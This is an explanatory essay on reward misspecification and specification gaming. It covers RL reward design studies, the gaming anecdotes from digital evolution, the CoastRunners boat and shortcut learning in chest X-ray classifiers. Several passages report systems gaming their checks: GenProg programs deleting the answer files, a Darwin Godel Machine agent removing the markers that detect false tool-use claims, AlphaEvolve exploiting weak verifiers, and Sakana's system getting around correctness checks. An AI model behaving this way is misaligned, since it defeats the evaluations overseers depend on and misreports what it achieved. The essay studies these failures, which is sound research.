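Testing does not reliably correct the mistake, because a good result may depend on the algorithm used in the test. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one. In the human study, one participant tried one reward function but submitted another. A standard algorithm later scored about 138,000 over its training with the first function and about 1,000 with the submitted one.

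Reading the reward function does not reliably help either. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of grid and asked 11 RL practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions. The participants could watch 12 sample runs that the researchers had ranked from best to worst. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, and the average success rate was 65%. The average rose to 93% when participants also saw a score for how closely each reward function's ranking of whole runs matched the researchers' ranking. The sample is small, but the improvement fits Booth and colleagues' explanation, since the score makes people compare totals.

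### Flaws that only a better agent finds

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train an agent for longer after settling on a reward than while tuning it. The final agent may then be more capable than any the designer watched. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment on how more capable agents behave under flawed rewards. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each with a "true" reward, which they measured but did not use in training. They varied the size of the models by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

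In one of the traffic simulations, an RL policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal includes a short average commute, but the flawed reward uses the average speed of all the cars instead. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger models kept the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are driving on the highway at 100 km/h, and a merging car would slow everyone to 90. If the car merges, the average speed of the 21 cars is 90 km/h. If it stays on the ramp at a speed of zero, the average is about 95. The reward was just as flawed for the small models, but a designer who tested only those would have seen the car merge normally.

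The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the model passed a certain size. In most of the simulations, the flawed and true rewards rose and fell together across ordinary runs, even where they later diverged during training. A designer could therefore find that the flawed reward closely matched the true one and still get a harmful policy.

In the other four cases, larger models did no such harm, so greater capability made exploitation more likely but not certain. One Riverraid reward encouraged the agent to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game's score, which comes mostly from shooting. The larger models flew so much better that they passed more checkpoints and scored more points anyway. With the other Riverraid reward, model size made no difference, but longer training eventually lowered the true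 reward.

The five harmful cases also depend on what Pan and colleagues counted as the true reward. Larger models that controlled insulin reduced the patient's medical risk, which the training reward measured, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the true goal to be a low cost for a patient with little money. They also wrote all nine flaws themselves, so their results don't show how often designers make such mistakes. The driving review and the grid experiment are better evidence of that.

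### Rewards written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write reward functions. The model writes several in code, an RL algorithm trains a policy with each, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. This is the trial and error that the driving teams used, but faster. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study, compares such methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, training 40 policies in a typical search. It notes that the resulting rewards typically achieve much higher benchmark scores than those people write.

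Two of the tasks, walking and crawling with a humanoid robot, come from a benchmark whose own reward combines posture, forward speed and low effort. Of 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75% on this reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs instead of walking or crawling as a person would. There were only two raters, both study authors who knew its purpose. They counted a policy as natural if the robot did the task the way the rater expected.

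A second test in the same study depends less on the raters' taste. The researchers hand-wrote two simple policies, one that hops while facing backward and one that rocks in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained robots. The benchmark's reward can therefore be high for behavior that hardly anyone would call walking or crawling, whichever algorithm produces it. In another task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

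Searching for higher scores cannot correct a flaw in the score that guides the search. Some methods instead use a model to evaluate video of the robot. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model's judgments matched the benchmark score least closely for the highest-scoring policies, and human raters' judgments matched it more closely for those policies.

### Writing a reward and inheriting one

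The language models wrote the rewards for training the humanoid robots, but the people who built the benchmark wrote the flawed score. Everyone else who uses the benchmark inherits that score. Many RL researchers similarly work with rewards they didn't design. Their textbooks usually treat the reward as given, and they compare algorithms on games and simulations that already have a score. Muslimani and colleagues point out that researchers often neglect reward design because they assume a well-defined reward is available.

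*Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a 2013 survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters, contrasts robotics with the standard benchmarks. A robot's trials are slow and costly, so the reward has to lead it quickly to success, and somebody who knows the task has to design that reward by hand. The survey calls specifying the goal "an often underestimated problem", which suggests that many researchers, even in robotics, gave it little thought. Researchers working on self-driving cars also have to design their own rewards. The five closely studied papers that used the CARLA driving simulator each had a different reward function, because there was no standard one to adopt.

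Researchers who use an existing reward function can still see strange behavior. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier paper that briefly mentions agents looping in three Atari games to collect the same small reward repeatedly. They describe the loops as suboptimal, meaning the agents could have scored more by playing on. A researcher comparing algorithms would reasonably blame the algorithm and try to improve its search. Changing how the game is scored might also stop the looping, but the results would no longer be comparable with other researchers' results.

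Experience with misspecified rewards is therefore mostly limited to people who design rewards, and only some RL researchers do. A researcher who tests a new algorithm on Atari has much in common with one who trains a classifier on a standard set of labeled images. Both work toward an objective that someone else chose and succeed by scoring well on it.

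## Digital evolution and the CoastRunners boat race

Researchers in digital evolution breed computer programs and simulated creatures instead of training them by RL, but they too usually have to design their own scores. They had seen specification gaming by 1994, four years before Randløv and Alstrøm published their report of the circling bicycle. For the next two decades they mostly fixed each case, told colleagues about it and moved on. In 2016, two people at the AI company OpenAI saw an RL system fail in the same way in a boat-racing game and presented it publicly as a warning.

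An evolutionary algorithm begins with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones. A fitness function, the counterpart of a reward function, scores each candidate. The algorithm copies the best scorers, makes small random changes to the copies and discards most of the other candidates. It repeats this cycle for many generations. To evolve a walking robot, a researcher might score each candidate by how far it gets before it falls.

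The fitness function usually scores a whole trial, whereas RL typically gives a reward at every step. The bicycle rode in circles because sensible rewards for single steps added up to a reward for completing a lap. Researchers who use evolution can avoid that mistake by scoring the whole trial, but they can still measure the wrong thing.

### Falling creatures and a perfect landing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of this kind from the researchers involved. One comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature's body evolved together with the small neural network that moved its joints. Sims scored the creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and scored well by falling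 over. Some added a somersault to get farther.

Suppose a creature is a rigid pole h meters tall that tips over around its foot. Its center starts directly above the foot and lands h/2 meters to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is h/20 meters per second. A 2-meter pole scores 0.1 and a 10-meter pole scores 0.5. Every mutation that lengthens the pole raises the score a little, so selection favors taller poles, while a leg adds nothing until its joints move in a useful rhythm. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before the measurement began, so tall creatures had already fallen.

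Peter Krcah, who later evolved creatures to jump, ran into two loopholes in a row. The first fitness function measured the highest point that a creature's center of gravity reached. Some creatures jumped, but others were tall towers that stood still. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground, since a motionless tower can't raise its lowest block. Some of the new scores were nearly ten times higher, but the creatures that earned them had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Judged by score alone, they looked like a great success, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching them move.

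In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good program stops the plane without putting too much force on the plane, the cable or the pilot. But the simulator had a bug that made numbers above a certain size roll over to zero, much as a five-digit counter goes from 99999 to 00000. Some programs braked so hard that the simulator recorded a force of zero, and they received perfect scores.

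Low force was a sensible thing to ask for, so Feldt's mistake was trusting the simulator's arithmetic. Unlike Krcah, Feldt noticed the problem because the task looked hard enough to need many generations, yet nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. People who know a task well enough to find a high score suspicious can therefore catch specification gaming without watching any behavior, and they can do the same when training a classifier.

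GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, comes closer still to supervised learning. In one set of experiments, it scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. These files were in effect error-free labels. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the files, and the test gave a perfect score to any program when it had no correct output to compare against. An ordinary classifier learns from labels in much the same way, but it cannot delete them because it can only output an answer. GenProg did not use RL, but the failure was possible because its programs could act on the system that scored them.

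### Stories for the conference dinner

Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes by sending a call to mailing lists in digital evolution. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts came from the people who did the work, who became co-authors, so they are more reliable than the versions that had passed from one lab to another. But the collection can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because it leaves out the experiments in which the fitness function worked. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey to find out how common surprises are, though they think the most common one in the field is probably the gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

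Before 2018, researchers passed these stories on mainly by word of mouth, in their labs and at conferences, where they served as "comic relief during talks". In their research, they treated the incidents as obstacles, fixed the bug or changed the experiment, and then published the final version as though it had been the only one. Lehman and colleagues put this down partly to academic convention, because reviewers often object to papers that describe failed attempts. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a page that presents the project's video, also links to an outtake reel called "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which shows some of the creatures' methods of cheating.

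The collection divides its stories into four groups, and by number of headings only about two fifths of it concerns misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs. The rest describes unexpected but valid solutions and results that resemble those of living evolution. One of the collection's aims was to persuade biologists that digital evolution is creative in the way that nature is, and a creature that defeats its designer's intentions supports that claim. The discussion at the end does connect the misspecified fitness functions with AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing accidents and other harm, and it takes the term "reward hacking" from that field.

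A year later, the collection's first author addressed the neglect more directly in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019). Lehman reports that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms has seen an intuitive fitness function produce undesirable behavior. They usually patch the function, sometimes find a new exploit, and patch it again. They tend not to publish these failures because they look like the experimenter's fault. The failures also did little damage, because in a simulation they seldom wasted more than time and effort, and researchers kept their simulated worlds so bare that a robot had nothing valuable to break. Lehman notes that most AI safety research was being done in other parts of machine learning.

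So exposure alone did not produce concern. By Lehman's account, almost everyone in the field had encountered the problem, but few had studied it as a safety problem. This is one insider's impression, and Lehman's wish to interest colleagues in safety may have biased it, but it fits how the earlier stories had circulated.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the computer game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so it included the game in an internal set of tests for RL systems and used the score as the reward.

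The trained system steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, the system's average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

The boat scored more than people who raced, so its circling can't be blamed on poor search alone. In the earlier Atari loops, by contrast, the systems could have scored more by playing on, and poor search may have contributed to the bicycle's circles. Better search might have found the boat a strategy that scored even higher than circling in the lagoon, but the reward was clearly higher for circling than for racing as people normally do it.

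Krakovna and colleagues present the boat as a case of badly designed reward shaping, with the points for targets as the intermediate reward. In the original account, though, those points came with the game, and nobody at OpenAI had added them to speed up learning. Clark and Amodei recognized the flaw even though, like most people who test algorithms on Atari, they hadn't designed the reward themselves.

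The kind of game probably helped. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm from the University of Freiburg that exploited a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert. After a particular sequence of moves, the game failed to advance to the second level, the platforms blinked and the score kept rising. The exploit raised the highest score by an AI system from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Q\*bert players want a high score, so the result can count as a record as well as a bug. In a race like CoastRunners, a boat that never crosses the finish line has obviously not done what its designers wanted.

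Clark and Amodei called the behavior harmless and amusing in a video game, but drew a general lesson from it. Designers often find it difficult or impossible to capture exactly what they want a system to do, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. These often work well, but sometimes lead to undesired or dangerous actions. A designer could have tried to repair this particular reward by adding points for progress around the course, but Clark and Amodei proposed research on ways to depend less on handwritten rewards, such as having the system imitate human players or learn from people's judgments of its driving. They also warned that a neural network might learn a flawed reward that gives high values to outcomes nobody wants.

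### A worry in search of an example

Amodei was worried about misspecified rewards before the CoastRunners boat began to circle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author was Amodei, had appeared six months earlier and included a section on reward hacking. It predicted that the problem would become more common as AI systems and their environments grew more complex.

One of its examples came from digital evolution. Researchers had used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time by producing a regular signal, but the algorithm produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell reported the circuit in 2002 in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, and saw it as a clue to how new senses might evolve. Fourteen years later, Amodei and the other safety researchers used the radio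 as evidence that powerful AI systems might not do what people ask.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to a conference on AI, Clark (2025) recalls how he and Amodei reacted to the boat. "I love this boat", Amodei said on seeing the recording. "It explains the safety problem." Clark says that the boat seemed to contain the things they saw ahead. They had been watching AI systems improve with more computing power, expected far more capable ones and were a little frightened. Clark was speaking nine years after the event and arguing that people should be afraid of AI, and some details have changed. He remembers a single high-score barrel in the center of the course, but the original post describes three targets in a lagoon. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* still supports his main point, since it shows that the interest in future systems came before the boat.

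A short video made the boat easy to understand, and people could share it without explaining any RL. But video can't fully explain the different responses, because Sims had equally vivid footage of creatures cheating and presented it as bloopers. The researchers' goals mattered more. Sims wanted creatures that walk, so he saw falling over as a problem to prevent, while Clark and Amodei saw the boat's failure as the result worth reporting. Clark had also been a technology journalist before joining OpenAI, which may have made a public post a more natural choice than a conference paper.

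Two people at one company are too small a sample to support much of a conclusion about whole fields. OpenAI could also attract more attention than most university labs, and RL was prominent in 2016, when an RL system beat one of the world's best Go players. Clark and Amodei might well have written the same post if they had used an evolutionary algorithm instead of RL to train their boat.

Safety researchers soon used both sets of stories as examples of the same problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for learning rewards from people, cites the boat and the evolution anecdotes together as evidence that systems exploit incorrect rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) opens with the boat and then the evolved radio. Events that digital evolution researchers had called surprises or cheating were now called reward hacking, as were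 failures in RL.

### Evolution with a language model

Researchers now often use language models to propose the changes that an evolutionary algorithm tests, and these systems exploit their scores too. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs to search for mathematical constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited weak checks instead of solving the problem. For instance, some problems require a function that is positive everywhere, but a computer can test it at only a limited number of points. A check that used only whole numbers would accept cos(2πx), which equals 1 at every whole number but −1 halfway between them.

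Researchers have become more willing to report such exploits, but they still deal with them in much the same way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that reward hacking was common even though another AI system reviewed the setup for known loopholes. One user recalled that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users typically ran a trial experiment, watched how it developed and restarted it with a revised score, much as Krcah had done. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents by letting them modify themselves. One agent was supposed to stop claiming that it had used software tools when it had not. Instead, it removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims, earning a high score without solving the problem. The paper presents this as a finding and calls it "objective hacking".

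These failures can do more than waste a researcher's time. In February 2025, Sakana AI had to correct its claims about a system that evolves faster code for graphics processors, after outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups it had announced. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the system had found a way around some of the checks for correct results.

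### Sixty-two examples

Krakovna's list, which the 2020 article on specification gaming drew on, is the best-known collection of such cases. It seems to offer direct evidence that specification gaming is a problem of RL and evolution. The table below groups the 62 entries in a later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, by training method. A few borderline cases could go in either of the first two rows.

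| Method | Entries | Source dated before 2016 | With a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 30 | 3 | 17 |
| Evolution or artificial life | 25 | 18 | 10 |
| Other | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 62 | 26 | 28 |

Only three RL entries have sources from before 2016: the bicycle, the soccer robot and a line-following robot from 2004. Evolution has 18, which is surprising if RL researchers met this problem first. The difference suggests that RL had too few early cases for people to show that the problem was widespread without examples from another field. It does not prove that evolution failed more often, because the list does not record how many experiments each field ran.

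No entry in the list is an ordinary classifier trained on labeled examples, but the way the list grew would have produced that result even if classifiers failed just as often. Krakovna and colleagues combined existing lists with contributions from AI researchers, and they credit 14 of the 25 evolution entries to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Those 14 make up almost a quarter of all the entries, and they came from a single call to digital evolution mailing lists. Nobody had sent a similar call to people who train classifiers, and contributors are likely to send examples like those already listed.

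The definition of specification gaming also favors reinforcement-learning examples, because it refers to behavior. Most people would not usually call labeling an image "behavior", although a literal reading of the definition could include the character reader that relies on a gray margin. When that system fails on pages from another scanner, they are more likely to say that it generalized badly. The list links separately to cases of "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system learns the wrong goal from training and pursues it in new situations. The list also favors visible failures, and nearly half its entries come with a picture or video.

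High standards of evidence did not keep classifiers out. One entry rests on a tweet about a robot vacuum that learned to drive backward because it had no bumper sensors on its back. Another cites a comment on a discussion site about a genetic algorithm that was meant to classify images but worked out the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. If the comment is accurate, the task was ordinary supervised learning, and the loophole existed because the evolved programs could measure file loading times.

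The CycleGAN entry fits the simple story least well because it involved neither RL nor evolution. CycleGAN is a neural network that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Its training objective rewarded it for recovering the original photograph from the map. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the network encoded the missing details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see.

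## X-ray classifiers that recognized the hospital

Ordinary classifiers can also score well without doing the intended task, though Krakovna's list doesn't include them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognize signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, was, as far as they knew, the first to try this in radiology.

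Zech and colleagues' 158,323 X-rays came from three US hospital systems: the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers think Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable machines used for people too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, because the program that assigned them from radiologists' reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

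The main score in the study is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Every test used images of patients who were not in the training data.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
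|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did worse at the other hospital than at their own. They also scored lower in Indiana, but that could be chance, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The network trained on data from both hospitals looked much better than the other two, with an AUC of 0.931. In Indiana its AUC fell to 0.815, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

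The score of 0.931 is odd even without the Indiana images. This network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 at NIH alone, about the same as the networks trained on a single hospital. Training on both hospitals hardly improved its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones at either place.

### How the hospital predicts pneumonia

The improvement came from comparing patients across hospitals. At the rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and simply scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. For a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, there are three possibilities:

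- The pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH (0.92 × 0.80, or about 74% of pairs). The rule ranks them correctly.
- The pneumonia image is from NIH and the other from Mount Sinai (about 2%). The rule ranks them wrongly.
- Both images are from the same hospital (about 25%). The rule has to guess and is right half the time.

The total is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule on the real test images and got 0.861, higher than any of their networks achieved at a single hospital. They added the comparison only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

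About three quarters of the pairs in the combined test compare patients at different hospitals, a comparison that a doctor at one hospital doesn't need to make. The published scores imply that the network trained on both hospitals ranked about 98% of those cross-hospital pairs correctly.

To use this shortcut, a network must recognize the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, whose appearance varies by hospital. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Differences in scanning, processing or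 image compression may have left traces across the whole picture.

This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
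|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital gave no information about pneumonia, the network scored about the same in Indiana as on its own test. As the hospital became more informative, the network's score rose on its own test and fell in Indiana. The rise is well established, and the shortcut clearly made the network look far better than it was. The fall is less certain because the margins of error for the Indiana scores overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three networks, so the larger training set may have helped.

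The difference would matter in a clinic that used the network to rule out pneumonia while still catching 95% of cases. At that threshold, the network trained on both hospitals could correctly rule out 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the combined test images, but only 23% in the NIH images alone and 23% in the Indiana images.

### Why the usual test missed it

Zech and colleagues divided the NIH and Mount Sinai patients in the usual way, with 70% for training, 10% for adjusting the training and 20% for the final test, and no patient in more than one group. This catches a network that has memorized its training images, because memorized answers are useless for new patients. But the test patients came from the same two hospitals, with the same tokens and the same difference in pneumonia rates, so recognizing the hospital worked as well in the test as in training.

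Images from elsewhere exposed the problem, but scoring each hospital separately would have done so too. This requires no new data, but someone has to suspect that the source of the images matters. Such differences are easy to miss, as Zech and colleagues found within Mount Sinai. Another of their networks correctly distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. Only afterwards, when they looked through images themselves, did the researchers learn that the two departments used different makes of scanner and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A network trained and tested at one hospital could have used these differences to predict pneumonia, and a separate score for each hospital would not have revealed it.

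The same mistake recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers quickly assembled lung scans from many sources. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. It also warns about collections in which the scans of infected and uninfected people come from different places. If the two groups share no sources, a model can classify every scan correctly by recognizing its source.

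### The horse and the copyright tag

Another classifier used a shortcut that was plainly visible in images researchers had used for years. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, collected automatically from Flickr, that show 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found that one type of classifier was using the tag to recognize horses.

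The classifier and a neural network had nearly equal scores for horses, 80.45% and 81.60%, on a measure of how well each ranked horse pictures above the rest. In hindsight the classifier's score looks suspicious, because the same classifier scored only 48% for cows and 50% for sheep. Nobody seems to have drawn the conclusion that Feldt drew from the perfect landings, perhaps because the neural network also did much better on horses than on cows.

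Bach and colleagues discovered the tag with a method that works backward through a classifier and divides its score among the image's pixels, producing a heatmap of the parts that counted most. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the other classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where a close look at the photograph showed the tag.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) went further and edited the pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labeled the picture "horse". They also wrote a program that sorts heatmaps into groups, so that nobody has to inspect thousands of them. The program showed that the neural network also used a shortcut, recognizing airplanes by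 strips of plain blue at the edges of the pictures. The researchers had created these strips by repeating the edge pixels to make the images square, as the network required. People had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing the shortcut.

According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organizers and participants of the PASCAL challenge overlooked the tags for many years. By contrast, anyone could see OpenAI's boat going in circles. But watching an RL system does not always reveal the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied one that played a pinball video game by nudging the table and never using the flippers. They note that this is hard to notice from the play alone, but a heatmap shows it within a single game.

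Lapuschkin and colleagues named both the horse classifier and the pinball player after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because it was reading the questioner's posture. In an appendix, Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the copyright tag with the CoastRunners boat and its misspecified reward.

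### Whether the objective was wrong

Most researchers would not call the pneumonia network's objective misspecified. Supervised learning minimizes a loss L summed over examples from a distribution D. On the usual view, L was fine, since it penalized wrong answers about pneumonia, but the network failed to generalize because the images in D did not represent the hospitals where doctors would use it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the same distinction, listing reward hacking under wrong objective functions and changes in the data separately. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, likewise separate specification gaming from cases where a system learns the wrong goal "even when the specification is correct". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent earns a reward only for collecting a coin. The reward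 is correct, as the X-ray labels could be, but during training reaching the end of the level nearly always goes with collecting the coin, so the agent learns to go to the end instead.

The case for calling it misspecification is that training minimizes the loss L summed over the dataset D, and the designers choose both. In supervised learning, the choice of examples specifies much of what the reward function specifies in RL. RL researchers already count some flaws outside the reward function as reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes exploited bugs in the learning environment, because the reward and the environment "jointly specify a task". Feldt's evolved braking programs similarly exploited a bug in the simulator. If simulator bugs count, it seems a lopsided collection of X-rays should too.

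Even with unlimited X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, recognizing the hospital would still raise the score, so the best possible model for that objective would do it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such failures structural in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots.

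They contrast this with underspecification, where many different models earn nearly the same test score and training picks one more or less arbitrarily. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple illustration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Either shape or location was enough to classify every image correctly. The network learned location, and nothing in the data indicated that the researchers wanted it to learn shape.

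D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same model several times, changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random numbers it starts from. In one experiment, the models predicted kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers then altered the records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their random starting numbers scored similarly on the ordinary test, but one reacted much more strongly to the changes, and the decisions that flipped were mostly different in each model. In a preliminary test, a model without the time of day in its data did just as well on the ordinary test, so the models did not need that shortcut to meet the objective.

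The pneumonia network therefore seems to be a case of objective misspecification, because its objective favored a network that used the hospital's identity over one that used only the lungs. The kidney models are a weaker case, because their objective failed to rule out the worse model but did not favor it.

The pneumonia shortcut could be blamed on the data, since it disappeared when both hospitals had the same rate of disease. Zech and colleagues mention an example that is harder to blame on the data, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A classifier could learn to look for the tube. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the classifier might pass a test on images from any number of hospitals, yet miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. The data could be limited to untreated patients,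 but choosing those patients means deciding what the classifier is for, which is a decision about the objective.

### What researchers tried to fix

Researchers called these failures "dataset bias", which suggests collecting better data, or problems of "robustness", which suggests testing on more varied data. Bach and colleagues recommended choosing another model or extending the dataset until the tag no longer helped. Zech and colleagues called for tests at a variety of hospitals and for networks designed for X-rays, although they also wanted developers to tailor each system to a carefully considered clinical question. RL researchers tend to examine the reward first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue" and advises anyone who sees reward rise without real improvement to check first for a loophole in the reward.

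Some supervised-learning researchers did change the objective, whatever name they gave the problem. Geirhos and colleagues list the loss function as one of four sources of shortcuts, because the usual loss for classifiers does little to make a network keep learning once it has found one simple clue. They cite researchers who changed the loss so that networks would use more of the evidence. The modified losses still train networks to predict the same labels, and leave open whether those labels, on those images, are a good proxy for the real task. Geirhos and colleagues did raise that question, warning that a dataset is useful only as long as it is a good proxy for the ability that researchers care about.

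It is also not clear that the names came first. People who train classifiers usually find it easier to get more images than to write a formula for "looks at the lungs", so they might have worked on the data whatever they called the problem. Better data also helps. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that first training a network on unlabeled X-rays from several sites raised its AUC at a new site by about 0.095. Training the network to hide which site an image came from was less dependable.

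The variety of names was a clearer problem. Geirhos and colleagues listed several existing names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, and proposed "shortcut learning" to cover them all. They also included reward hacking under the term, giving the example of a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Six years later, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that researchers still used separate names for the problem and mostly cited work from their own communities.

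Shortcuts remain common. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) reports that moving chest X-ray models between hospitals is still difficult, for much the same reasons as in 2018. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels. Developers build many other systems on these models.

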